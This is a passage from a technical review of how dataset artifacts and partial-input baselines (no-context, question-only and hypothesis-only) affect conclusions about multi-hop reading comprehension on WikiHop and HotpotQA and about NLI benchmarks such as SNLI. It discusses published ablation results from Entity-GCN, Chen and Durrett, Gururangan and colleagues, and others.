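Using context-free vectors keeps the wording of the documents out of a model only if no later part of the model processes the text. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Multiple Documents by Reasoning over Heterogeneous Graphs* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also started from GloVe vectors, but its model included a trained recurrent network that processed each document's words in order. The model scored 68.1% on the validation set, more than a single Entity-GCN with ELMo.

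BAG, a model by Cao and colleagues, builds a graph similar to Entity-GCN's, but from exact matches alone. It gives each mention a GloVe vector and an ELMo vector, along with part-of-speech and named-entity tags from a separate program that reads the text. The full model scored 66.5%, compared with 66.0% without the tags and 60.5% without the tags or ELMo. This last version is a better test than the GloVe version of Entity-GCN because no coreference system adds extra links to its graph.

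Tang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Documents with Path-based Graph Convolutional Network*, added nodes for the bridge entities. In one of their examples, the question is where Alexander John Ellis died, and the answer is Kensington. According to one document, he is buried in Kensal Green Cemetery, and according to another, the cemetery is partly in Kensington. Entity-GCN would have no node for the cemetery. To find bridge entities, their program takes the names and noun phrases from sentences about the question's subject and looks for the same expressions near a candidate answer in another document.

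Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2022), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Multihop Reasoning*, rebuilt Entity-GCN and the path-based model and tested them with several kinds of vector. They left out the coreference system. The table gives validation accuracy. A dash means the study did not include that combination, and the BAG scores are without tags.

| Model | GloVe only | ELMo only | Both |
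|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-GCN, De Cao and colleagues | 59.2% | 65.1% | – |
| BAG, Cao and colleagues | 60.5% | – | 66.0% |
| Entity-GCN, Staliūnaitė and colleagues | 61.9% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| The same, with bridge entities | 65.1% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Path-based model, Tang and colleagues | 64.5% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| The same, rebuilt by Staliūnaitė and colleagues | 63.2% | 66.7% | 66.5% |

In every row, GloVe alone reaches at least 90% of the best score. Researchers still use WikiHop to test language models, as in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), but a good score on WikiHop with real names is weak evidence that a model used the sentences.

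How much ELMo helps depends on the comparison. In the path-based model of Tang and colleagues, replacing GloVe with ELMo added 1.6 points, while adding ELMo to GloVe added 6.3. The larger figure is uncertain because Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who had no access to the original code, could not reproduce the reported 70.8%.

With bridge entities, the rebuilt GloVe version of Entity-GCN scored 65.1%, the same as the original with ELMo. This suggests that a good part of ELMo's contribution is information about which names occur near each other, rather than what the sentences state about them. It doesn't show that the wording is unnecessary, because the new nodes add words from the passages and their edges record which of those words share a sentence.

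Contextual embeddings do not always score higher than context-free ones. The rebuilt Entity-GCN scored 63.8% with RoBERTa, a later and usually stronger language model than ELMo. With bridge entities, it scored 64.2%, slightly less than with GloVe. A low score with a contextual embedding may therefore mean that the graph network uses it poorly, not that the sentences contain little useful information.

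### Does WikiHop require several hops?

De Cao and colleagues concluded from their ablations that WikiHop "genuinely requires multihop inference". They pointed out that their best model beat the ELMo version without the graph by 6.1 points with real names and 8.4 with masked ones. That version scores each mention separately, so it cannot combine passages.

However, their best model is an ensemble, a group of five separately trained networks whose predictions they combined. The version without the graph is a single network. A footnote in their paper notes that all five networks use the same ELMo vectors. This rules out better word vectors as an explanation, but combining several networks usually raises accuracy whatever their design. Comparing single models gives a fairer estimate:

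| Comparison | Real names | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks with the graph, minus one without | 6.1 points | 8.4 points |
| One network with the graph, minus one without | 2.7 points | 7.2 points |

More than half of the reported gain with real names came from the ensemble. The remaining 2.7 points, about 140 of the 5,129 validation questions, are probably not noise, since the standard deviation over five runs of the full model was only 0.11 points. The graph gave similar gains in later work, raising the rebuilt Entity-GCN of Staliūnaitė and colleagues from 62.5% to 65.8% and BAG from 63.3% to 66.5%. However, it added only 0.3 points to the rebuilt path-based model, tested without bridge entities. That model has an extra layer that compares the query with the mentions, which seems to do much of what the graph does.

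Even the 7.2-point gain doesn't show that WikiHop as a whole requires several hops. Without the graph, the model still got 63.2% of the masked questions right. It could not use familiar names, and it judged each mention by the text around it. Some of its answers will have been lucky guesses, but 63.2% is far above chance and about nine-tenths of the full model's score. So most of the questions that Entity-GCN can answer don't seem to need information to pass between mentions.

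The edge ablations give the multi-hop claim some support. Joining all the nodes with a single type of edge gave 62.7% with real names and 63.9% with masked ones, hardly better than no graph. So the gain in the ELMo model depends on information about which mentions share a name or a document, not just on mixing all the vectors. But the edges within documents were the most useful. Removing them lowered accuracy by 2.2 and 4.6 points, compared with 0.8 and 3.0 for match edges, which can connect different documents, and 1.0 and 0.1 for complement edges. When De Cao and colleagues had the model predict the edges itself, it scored 61.5% and 56.4%, worse than with no graph.

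Tu and colleagues tested the claim more directly, using crowd workers' judgements of how many documents each question needs. Their graph raised accuracy from 66.7% to 67.8% on the 2,069 questions that needed only one document, and from 67.0% to 71.0% on the 2,601 that needed several. We would expect this larger gain if the graph helps to combine documents. But without the graph, the model did just as well on the multi-document questions as on the others. Jiang and colleagues' models showed the same pattern, and it raises the same doubts here.

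### When the encoder can learn too

All the Entity-GCN results come from a model with a frozen encoder, the part that turns text into vectors. In *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?*, Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined how much freezing the encoder matters, using HotpotQA instead of WikiHop. They built a graph model on top of RoBERTa and tested removing the graph, once with RoBERTa frozen and once with it fine-tuned, or trained further on the task. They measured joint F1, which scores the answer and the choice of supporting sentences together.

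| Encoder | With graph | Without graph |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 63.75 | 59.76 |
| Fine-tuned | 73.93 | 73.78 |

The graph added 4 points to the frozen encoder's score and almost nothing to the fine-tuned one's. Shao and colleagues explain this by comparing the graph with self-attention, the mechanism that lets every word draw on every other word in models such as RoBERTa. Their graph network works similarly, but each name can draw only on names to which it has an edge. If every name has an edge to every other, this restriction disappears. The graph thus specifies which names can draw on which, and an encoder may be able to learn this from examples. As evidence, they replaced the graph on the frozen encoder with two ordinary self-attention layers and got 63.82, practically the same score as with the graph.

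These results may not carry over to WikiHop, which has more documents per question and a different answer format. But they weaken any inference from a graph ablation to the number of hops a question needs. The fine-tuned encoder received the selected paragraphs as one continuous text, so it could have connected them without a graph. It could also have found shortcuts in them, and the nearly equal scores are compatible with either explanation.

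## Scoring WikiHop candidates with no passages at all

Chen and Durrett's no-context baseline receives only the query and the candidates, and it answered 59.7% of WikiHop's questions correctly. The GloVe version of Entity-GCN scored about the same, although it also receives links between the names in the passages, without the passages' wording. Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, where a no-context model scored 68.0%.

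### Matching a query to a candidate

The baseline first converts text into vectors with a bidirectional GRU, a small recurrent network that processes the words in both directions. The query becomes a vector *h*, and each candidate *c*ᵢ becomes a vector *g*ᵢ. A table of learned weights *W* then combines the two into a score, known as a bilinear product:

score(*c*ᵢ) = sum over *j* and *k* of *g*ᵢ[*j*] × *W*[*j*, *k*] × *h*[*k*]

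The model picks the candidate with the highest score. Each weight controls how much one entry of the candidate's vector, combined with one entry of the query's vector, adds to that score. Suppose one entry of *h* is 1 for queries about employers and 0 for others, and one entry of *g*ᵢ is 1 for organizations and 0 for everything else. If the weight for this pair is 2, every organization gains 2 points on an employer query, and people and places gain nothing. Real vectors rarely have such tidy entries, but training still strengthens the combinations that pick out correct answers.

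Chen and Durrett compared the baseline with three models that use the passages. Coref-GRU is a recurrent network with extra connections between mentions of the same entity, and MHQA-GRN trains a graph network together with a recurrent one. The Entity-GCN score is for a single model with ELMo but without coreference edges. The table adds PathNet, from *Exploiting Explicit Paths for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (Kundu, Khot and colleagues, 2018). PathNet looks for two-step paths from the subject of the query to each candidate and scores them. All scores are for the development set.

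| Model | Uses the passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coref-GRU | Yes | 56.0% |
| No-context baseline | No | 59.7% |
| MHQA-GRN | Yes | 62.8% |
| Entity-GCN | Yes | 64.8% |
| PathNet | Yes | 67.4% |

Chen and Durrett also point out that their baseline scores far higher than the majority-candidate baseline (38.8%) and BiDAF (42.9%). Those two scores come from the test set, where all four passage-reading models in the table did 2 to 3 points better than on the development set, so the comparison probably understates the no-context model's lead.

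Models given the passages may still use them, even if a model without them scores well. Kundu and colleagues examined 50 multi-hop questions that PathNet had answered correctly. On average, 66% of its three highest-scoring paths gave a valid argument for the answer, compared with 46% of paths drawn at random from those leading to the correct candidate. A preference for a candidate would favor every path to it equally, so it can't easily explain why PathNet favored the valid ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that PathNet made some use of the text.

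### Three sources of a candidate prior

Chen and Durrett explain the baseline's success mainly by answer type. One WikiHop query is for the employer of a person named Navarro, and the only organization among the candidates is the National Autonomous University of Mexico. A model that has learned that employers are organizations can answer without any information about Navarro.

The type rule that Welbl and colleagues used to select candidates does not fully prevent this. If their source data lists a country as someone's employer, that country can become a candidate for other employer queries.

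Even partial filtering by type can raise accuracy well above chance. Suppose a program knows only which candidates have the right type, and guesses among those. On four questions with ten candidates each, it might do as follows:

| Candidates of the right type | Random guess | Guess within the type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% |
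| Average | 10% | 46% |

The program contains no facts about any subject, and its type information doesn't help on the last question. It still scores more than four times chance, mostly because of the one question that can be answered from type alone.

Candidates can also be scored by how often they are the answer. The majority-candidate baseline does this by counting, and a neural model can learn to do it too. If some entry of the query vector is nearly constant, the weights on that entry raise the scores of certain candidates on every question. PathNet scored 67.4% with separate weights for the two steps of a path and 66.7% with shared weights. Kundu and colleagues suspect that separate weights helped by letting the model learn how likely a candidate is to answer any question, "akin to a prior".

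A model can also learn associations between the content of a question and its answer. "Mumbai" in a query makes India more likely, and a Polish surname makes Poland a more likely citizenship. Unlike type and frequency, these associations depend on the particular subject, so they can distinguish between two candidates that are equally common answers of the same type.

The published scores don't show how much each source contributes. The majority-candidate baseline counts answers separately for each relation, so it already uses some information about type as well as frequency. The no-context model scores about 21 points higher, and that gain must come from recognizing the type of rarer candidates, from associations, or from both.

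The full Entity-GCN model of De Cao and colleagues did best on the relations for political party (85.5%), record label (83.0%) and publisher (81.5%), where names often include words such as "Party", "Records" or "Books". It did much worse on place of birth (51.0%) and place of death (50.0%), where most wrong candidates are presumably places too. This pattern fits type filtering but isn't clear evidence of it, because the easier relations also had fewer candidates and the model had the passages.

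Chen and Durrett tested only the complete query. Removing parts of it would better separate the sources of accuracy. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) describes an answer-only baseline, which ranks each option by the score a language model gives it without the question. If this beats random guessing, the options contain clues to the answer. On WikiHop, one could score the candidates alone to measure the effect of frequency, then add the relation to include the effect of type, and finally add the subject to include associations.

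### What the match with Entity-GCN shows

The no-context baseline scores 59.7%, about the same as the GloVe version of Entity-GCN with its graph (59.2%), so the graph's 8-point gain need not come from the documents. This difference is too small to rank the two models, especially since Chen and Durrett report 59.3% for the baseline in their slides.

But this compares two different designs. The GloVe version of Entity-GCN without a graph also receives little more than the query and the candidates, yet it scored 51.2%, 8.5 points below the no-context baseline. The choice of network thus matters about as much as the graph. Chen and Durrett trained a recurrent network on the words of each candidate, whereas Entity-GCN passes fixed vectors for the candidates through ordinary layers. Entity-GCN also can't choose a candidate unless it has found a mention of it in the passages, and De Cao and colleagues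 acknowledge that their matching may miss some mentions.

The two models may also have reached similar totals by answering different questions correctly. A better test, which De Cao and colleagues did not run, would give Entity-GCN one node per candidate, connect all the nodes, and use no information from the documents. If it also scored about 59%, comparing candidates would be enough to explain the gain. If it stayed near 51%, the document links would probably be responsible.

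Even with the same kind of model, a no-context baseline can mislead if its instructions differ from those used with context. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested language models with and without facts from a knowledge graph. When the models were told to use only the supplied facts, but could answer from memory if given none, the facts seemed to hurt performance on questions with three or four hops. When the models were told to use only supplied facts in both conditions, the facts raised F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.809 for one hop and 0.147 for four. However, a model that obeys this instruction can hardly answer without facts, so the matched baseline is almost guaranteed to score close to zero.

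### HotpotQA as a multiple-choice test

HotpotQA has no candidate lists, so Chen and Durrett made one for each question by drawing nine entities at random from the passages and adding the correct answer. They then trained the no-context baseline and two networks that read the passages, BiDAF++ and MemNet, to choose among the ten. BiDAF++ extends BiDAF, and MemNet is a memory network, which goes over the text several times and updates its representation of the question each time.

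They also trained BiDAF++ to find the answer span in the text and gave it the candidate list only at test time, when it picked the highest-scoring span that matched a candidate.

| Model | Trained to | HotpotQA, ten options | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-context baseline | Choose a candidate | 68.0% | 59.7% |
| MemNet | Choose a candidate | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| BiDAF++ | Choose a candidate | 70.0% | 61.3% |
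| BiDAF++ | Find a span | 76.0% | 59.9% |

Chen and Durrett conclude that the models trained on multiple choice do not learn multi-hop reasoning. Having the passages improved these models' scores only a little, but that does not establish how the models reached their answers.

The span-trained BiDAF++ gets more out of the HotpotQA passages than the similar multiple-choice version. A likely reason is that matching questions to candidates already answers most of the multiple-choice training questions correctly, so training does little to push the model beyond this matching. The design of the multiple-choice version may also contribute, because it compresses the passages into a summary before comparing them with the candidates and may lose information that the span version keeps.

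Span training did not help on WikiHop. The dataset doesn't mark where the answer is in the text, so Chen and Durrett trained the model to find the answer's first occurrence, which may be in an irrelevant passage.

The multiple-choice format also hid a large difference between the two networks. When they had to produce spans without a list, BiDAF++ scored 56.5 F1 on HotpotQA and MemNet scored 26.1, but with ten options they were 1.3 points apart. The list helps a weaker model most because it excludes wrong answers that the model would otherwise have to reject by reading. But a high span score doesn't prove multi-hop reasoning either, since Chen and Durrett found that a model restricted to one sentence at a time could often locate the answer.

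Answer options still help much newer models. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 216 multi-hop questions to 16 language models, once with four options and three times without. The wrong options were the endpoints of false chains that the researchers had planted in the text. All 16 models scored higher with options, by 9 to 27 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 52.6% to 79.6%. Guessing on the questions it had missed would have raised its score only to about 64%. Qwen 3.7 Max rose from 26.4% to 35.2%, less than it would have gained by guessing, and its wrong options may have included answers that the false chains had already led it to.

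### More options or better options

Chen and Durrett also increased the number of options on HotpotQA from 10 to 50. All the models did worse, but the lead of BiDAF++ over the no-context baseline stayed small:

| Options | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in points | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Random options are easy to rule out by type. One HotpotQA question asks in which city a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. Chen and Durrett's slides list eight candidates from the passages, including the Oberoi family, a fiber technology company and the Middle East. Only Delhi, Mountain View and Dubai are cities, so someone who guesses only among the cities has a one-in-three chance of being right instead of one in eight.

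Adding more random options doesn't remove this advantage. Let *n* be the number of options and *p* the probability that a random wrong option has the right type. A program that guesses within the type has an expected accuracy of:

(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / (*n* × *p*)

If *p* is 0.1, the expected score is 65% with 10 options and 20% with 50, compared with 10% and 2% for random guessing. The score falls as options are added, but it rises relative to chance, from 6.5 times to 10 times. This value of *p* is invented, but the example shows that type filtering alone could score close to the baseline's 68.0%. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that a well-constructed multiple-choice test might be harder. The 68.0% therefore applies to their multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, not to the original, which has no answer options.

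*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of wrong options affects accuracy. Five language models averaged 75.8% on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages and four options per question. The researchers then gave the models five questions at once with a shared list of 20 options, in which every wrong option was a correct answer to an unrelated question. Accuracy rose to 84.2%, despite the longer list. When the 20 options instead came from the five questions themselves, all about the same passage, accuracy fell to 59.6%.

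However, harder options did not make the passages more necessary. In a separate comparison, models lost an average of 56% of their accuracy on QuALITY without the passage when given the usual four options, and 49% when given the shared list of plausible ones. On RACE, a reading test from school exams, the losses were 43% and 37%. Random guessing adds less to a score when the list is long, so the accuracy that remained with the shared list is harder to attribute to luck.

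### Advice to dataset builders

Chen and Durrett advise researchers to prefer models trained on answer spans, which can't use a candidate list as a shortcut during training. For multiple-choice data, they recommend running a no-context baseline to check for strong correlations between questions and candidates. They also recommend testing new multi-hop datasets with a model that scores each sentence separately.

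Some later work includes a no-context check. *NovelHopQA* (2025), a multi-hop test based on long narratives, reports that language models had low accuracy on a sample of 800 questions when given no context or irrelevant context. Eltahir and colleagues used a no-context check to filter QuALITY, discarding every question that at least two of three language models answered correctly without the passage. This removed 49.7% of the 3,972 questions, whereas guessing would have removed only 15.6%. A fourth model, not used for filtering, still answered 33% of the remaining questions correctly without the passage, compared with 25% by chance.

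These checks use general-purpose language models, while Chen and Durrett trained their baseline on WikiHop questions. A general-purpose model may have learned more facts, but it hasn't been trained on thousands of examples that show which answers a particular dataset favors. A benchmark can therefore pass such a check and still contain shortcuts that a model trained on it could learn.

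## Hypothesis-only and question-only baselines on other datasets

Two teams had already run a test like Chen and Durrett's on natural language inference (NLI), where the task is to label a premise as entailing a hypothesis, contradicting it or being neutral. They trained programs to choose the label from the hypothesis alone.

On SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, always choosing the most common label gives 34.3% accuracy. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% with a classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighboring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a recurrent network. On MultiNLI, which covers more varied kinds of text, the two models scored between 52% and 56%, compared with about 35% for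 the most common label.

### Words that give the label away

For SNLI, crowd workers read a photograph's caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three sentences: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. They repeated a few patterns. To contradict a caption about an activity, they often wrote that the person was asleep. For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective. For one that had to be true, they replaced a specific word such as "guitar" with a general one such as "instrument".

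Poliak and colleagues found such words by computing, for each word in the hypotheses, how often it occurred with each label:

| Word | Occurrences | Most common label | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52 | Contradiction | 100% |
| sleeping | 108 | Contradiction | 88% |
| tall | 44 | Neutral | 93% |
| instrument | 20 | Entailment | 90% |

Some of the workers' habits may come from the instructions, which showed a sample caption about two dogs running through a field with the answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Gururangan and colleagues point out that in the finished data, "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment and purpose clauses signs of a neutral label. Length is also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

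Hypotheses written by language models reveal the label even more than those written by people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write hypotheses using the SNLI instructions. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples, mostly to contradict a caption about something else.

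Deleting the easy examples afterwards can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues explain that if a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then signal that the label is *not* contradiction. Another approach is to keep such examples but give them less weight in training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does this using a hypothesis-only model. Without the reweighting, accuracy on SNLI was 0.20 points lower. It's unclear from this figure whether the model relied less on the clues, because SNLI's test set contains them too.

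### Habits, grammar and knowledge

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only baseline on ten NLI datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, for reasons that varied. In one dataset, a program had generated many of the false hypotheses by swapping in a word that didn't fit, which often broke the grammar. Only 20% of 50 hypotheses that the baseline correctly labeled as not entailed were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labeled as entailed.

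Another dataset covers the participants in an event, with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". The hypothesis-only baseline scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result with the premise, 80.6%. It had learned that experts have feelings and campaigns don't. This is a shortcut if the aim is to test reading, but it will work outside the dataset because it is true of the world, unlike the association between "sleeping" and contradiction.

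On a third dataset, the baseline scored 49.95%, no better than chance, even though a person can usually tell which hypotheses are true without seeing the premise. From the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient", the builders made the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" and a false one in which the people are obedient. The hypothesis repeats all of the premise except the pronoun, so a person loses little by not seeing the premise. The baseline's failure therefore reflects its limits at least as much as the design of the dataset.

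In multi-hop reading, the question and candidates correspond to the hypothesis and the passages to the premise, so a hypothesis-only baseline is the counterpart of the no-context baseline that scored 59.7% on WikiHop. But the partial input *should* reveal less in SNLI than in WikiHop. "The boy is asleep" is true of some photographs and false of others, so the hypothesis alone should not determine the label. The Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in India whichever passages come with the question. A good no-context score on a reading test may therefore come partly from knowledge, while a good hypothesis-only score on SNLI is harder to explain that way.

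### Random questions and gibberish passages

Kaushik and Lipton tested reading-comprehension models with only the passage or only the question. For the passage-only version of a dataset, they kept each passage and its answer but paired them with a random question. For the question-only version, they kept the question and answer but randomized the passage. When a network had to select its answer from the text, as on SQuAD, they placed the candidate answers among random words. This let them use the same networks unchanged.

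One of their datasets was the Children's Book Test. Each passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. There are ten candidate answers, all of the same part of speech, so random guessing scores 10%. The table gives accuracy, except for SQuAD, where it gives F1.

| Test | Network | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
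|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books, names | Memory network | 35.0% | 29.1% | 24.1% |
| Children's books, names | Gated attention reader | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's books, common nouns | Gated attention reader | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Children's books, verbs | Memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's books, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| CNN | Gated attention reader | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
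| Who-did-What, stricter version | Gated attention reader | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD, F1 | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

For verbs and prepositions, the memory network scored higher without the story. A missing preposition usually depends on the words next to it, and the earlier sentences seem only to have interfered with the network's predictions. For names, removing the story lowered the memory network's score by only 5.9 points, but it lowered the score of the gated attention reader, a stronger network, by 24.3 points on the same questions. The gap between full and partial input thus depends on how well the full-input model uses the text, and a weak model can make a benchmark look more solvable without the text than it is.

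The same caution applies to bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks with a vocabulary of about 150 words. On one task, the memory network scored 60% without the question and 39% with it, so it was not making good use of the question. On another task, it scored 91% from the question alone and 93% with the full input, which is better evidence of a shortcut because the full-input score is high.

CNN and SQuAD came out best, and Kaushik and Lipton call both well designed. They attribute the large drop on CNN to its masked names. Even so, 25.6% accuracy without the article is surprisingly high, since the markers that replace the names are arbitrary. This may be because the gibberish preserved how often each marker had occurred, which is a useful clue in the real articles.

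A further experiment kept only the last of the 20 sentences in the children's stories. On names, a version of the memory network scored 22.8% with that sentence alone and 22.6% with all 20. On common nouns, its score fell from 31.6% with all 20 sentences to 24.8% with only the last. These low scores come from a weak network, but they support Kaushik and Lipton's advice to check how much of the passage a test requires, not just whether it requires any.

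### Removing one feature at a time

Sugawara and colleagues ran finer-grained tests. They fine-tuned BERT-large on ten reading datasets, then applied 12 ablations, each removing one feature from the test questions or passages. HotpotQA was the main multi-hop dataset among the ten. The table compares it with SQuAD and with RACE, which has four answer options per question.

| Input at test time | HotpotQA, F1 | SQuAD, F1 | RACE, accuracy |
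|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 63.6 | 91.5 | 68.8% |
| Question reduced to "who", "when" and so on | 15.0 | 15.2 | 56.7% |
| Passage without function words such as "the" and "of" | 56.2 | 80.7 | 62.0% |
| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 16.9 | 68.5 | 52.1% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 43.1 | 62.1 | 59.7% |
| Sentences in random order | 53.7 | 90.3 | 66.8% |
| Pronouns removed | 63.4 | 91.2 | 68.3% |
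| Every word replaced by its part of speech and a number | 16.8 | 61.2 | 26.1% |

Removing pronouns, logical words such as "not" or causal words such as "because" made almost no difference on any of the three datasets. Across all ten datasets, BERT kept an average of 89.2% of its score without function words and 78.5% with the words of each sentence shuffled. The questions it could answer therefore rarely depended on grammar.

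On RACE, BERT scored 41.0% without the passage, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Question-only models get almost nothing right on SQuAD, but the last row of the table shows that answering its questions can require little understanding. For that test, Sugawara and colleagues retrained BERT on text in which "appear" might become "verb 4" and "Lourdes" might become "noun 25". Each word kept the same number within a question and its passage, but the numbers changed from one passage to another. BERT scored 61.2 F1 by matching patterns of repeated codes.

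This worked much less well on HotpotQA, where the score was 16.8. Removing the irrelevant paragraphs, which left only the two relevant ones, raised it to 56.4, compared with 76.3 for ordinary text with the same paragraphs removed. Much of HotpotQA's resistance to pattern matching therefore comes from its distractor paragraphs. The low score with only the sentences most similar to the question does not prove that the questions need several passages, because the sentence with the answer may not be the one that shares the most words with the question.

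When BERT was both trained and tested on HotpotQA with shuffled sentences, it scored 66.8, higher than with intact text. To keep the answer in one piece, Sugawara and colleagues cut each sentence into segments of the same length as the correct answer and shuffled those. The cuts may have raised BERT's score by revealing where an answer could begin and end. They may also have raised the 46.1 F1 that it reached after training on fully shuffled HotpotQA passages.

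They also tested people on altered versions of 20 SQuAD questions and 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly in their original form. When the words of the passage were shuffled, people could find a reason for the answer in 30% of the RACE questions, while BERT got 75% right. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests that BERT was using clues in the options that people don't notice.

### When a low score hides a simple pattern

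Dataset builders often cite a low score on a partial-input baseline as evidence that their test is sound. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that models scored between 21% and 29% F1 from the hypothesis alone, compared with about 77% to 88% with the premise. It concludes that the data is robust against simple artifacts because the hypothesis-only scores are below the 33.3% expected from guessing. But if F1 is averaged over the three labels, a program that always gives the same label scores about 17%. "Neutral" is a sensible answer when there is no premise, and a model that always gives it will score below chance whether or not the hypotheses contain clues.

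A low score without the context is more informative when the test has no options to choose from. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), where models carry out tasks using real-life context, GPT-5.4 completed 19.3% of the tasks with the context and 1.7% without it. Stored knowledge is therefore very unlikely to account for much of the 19.3%, though the model may not have needed to use the context in the intended way.

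Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI to show how much these conclusions differ. In the first, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, so no hypothesis-only model can beat chance, but a model given the premise can read the label from it.

A premise-only baseline would expose that trick. The second version is the code-word example from earlier, which defeats both baselines. They add one of the letters A, C and E to the premise and one of B, D and F to the hypothesis:

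| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a single letter leaves all three labels equally likely.

Because that dataset was artificial, Feng and colleagues also searched the real SNLI for patterns that involve both the premise and the hypothesis. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full input. The gain corresponds to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong.

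In one of these examples, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly predicted contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in SNLI captions are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact, since the word "camera" alone doesn't contradict anything. It could also be weak evidence, because people tend to smile at cameras. Either way, the model got the answer without information about what the boy was doing, and an ordinary hypothesis-only baseline could not have revealed this.

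For multi-hop tests, the equivalent is a shortcut that combines the question with a small part of the passages. WikiHop's document cues are a mild example, since a no-context baseline can't use them.

### What a high score leaves open

Gururangan and colleagues also split SNLI's test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabeled. Three strong models of the time, given the full input, scored 92% to 93% on the easy examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts in the hypothesis.

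A model that used only the same clues as the classifier would get every hard example wrong. Scores of about 70% on these examples mean that the models were usually doing something else, most likely using the premise. The gap between the two sets could come from reliance on clues, but the hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons or more often mislabeled.

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, tried to isolate the effect of the hypothesis. They took a version of RoBERTa trained for NLI and replaced every premise with "Something is happening". Almost any hypothesis is neutral given that premise, so a model that used the premise should match the original label about a third of the time. RoBERTa matched 51.4% of the labels on easy examples and 28.1% on hard ones. With the real premises, it scored 98.9% and 83.1%. So clues in the hypothesis influence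 the model when the premise is uninformative, but the premises in the ordinary test are informative.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited examples to test what happens when an informative premise conflicts with a misleading clue. They chose examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain clues. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she is walking the ox in a lush green field, contradicts this. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara. One researcher made the edits, and the other labeled the results without seeing the intended answers.

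Half of the 600 examples came from SNLI, and half came from a related task in which the program must predict whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

| RoBERTa with | SNLI | Related task |
|---|---|---|
| Partial input, original examples | 70% | 65% |
| Full input, original examples | 91% | 82% |
| Full input, edited examples | 73% | 76% |

The bottom row averages the results for each kind of label change. A model that relied only on the clue in the unchanged part would keep predicting the old label and score close to zero. The word-counting model came much closer to that, with 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the others, even though it had the full input. Its low scores also make it unlikely that RoBERTa succeeded by using obvious words in the new premises.

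Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score shows that a model *might* be ignoring the context, but not that it is. The evidence supports this for RoBERTa on SNLI. But the clues may still hurt accuracy, which was 18 points lower on the edited SNLI examples than on the ordinary test set. They may also explain why RoBERTa did worst when a neutral pair became an entailment, since neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details, such as purposes and adjectives, that remain after the premise has changed.

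None of this conflicts with Feng and colleagues' argument, which concerns how a benchmark can be solved rather than what a given model does.

### Measuring what the passages add

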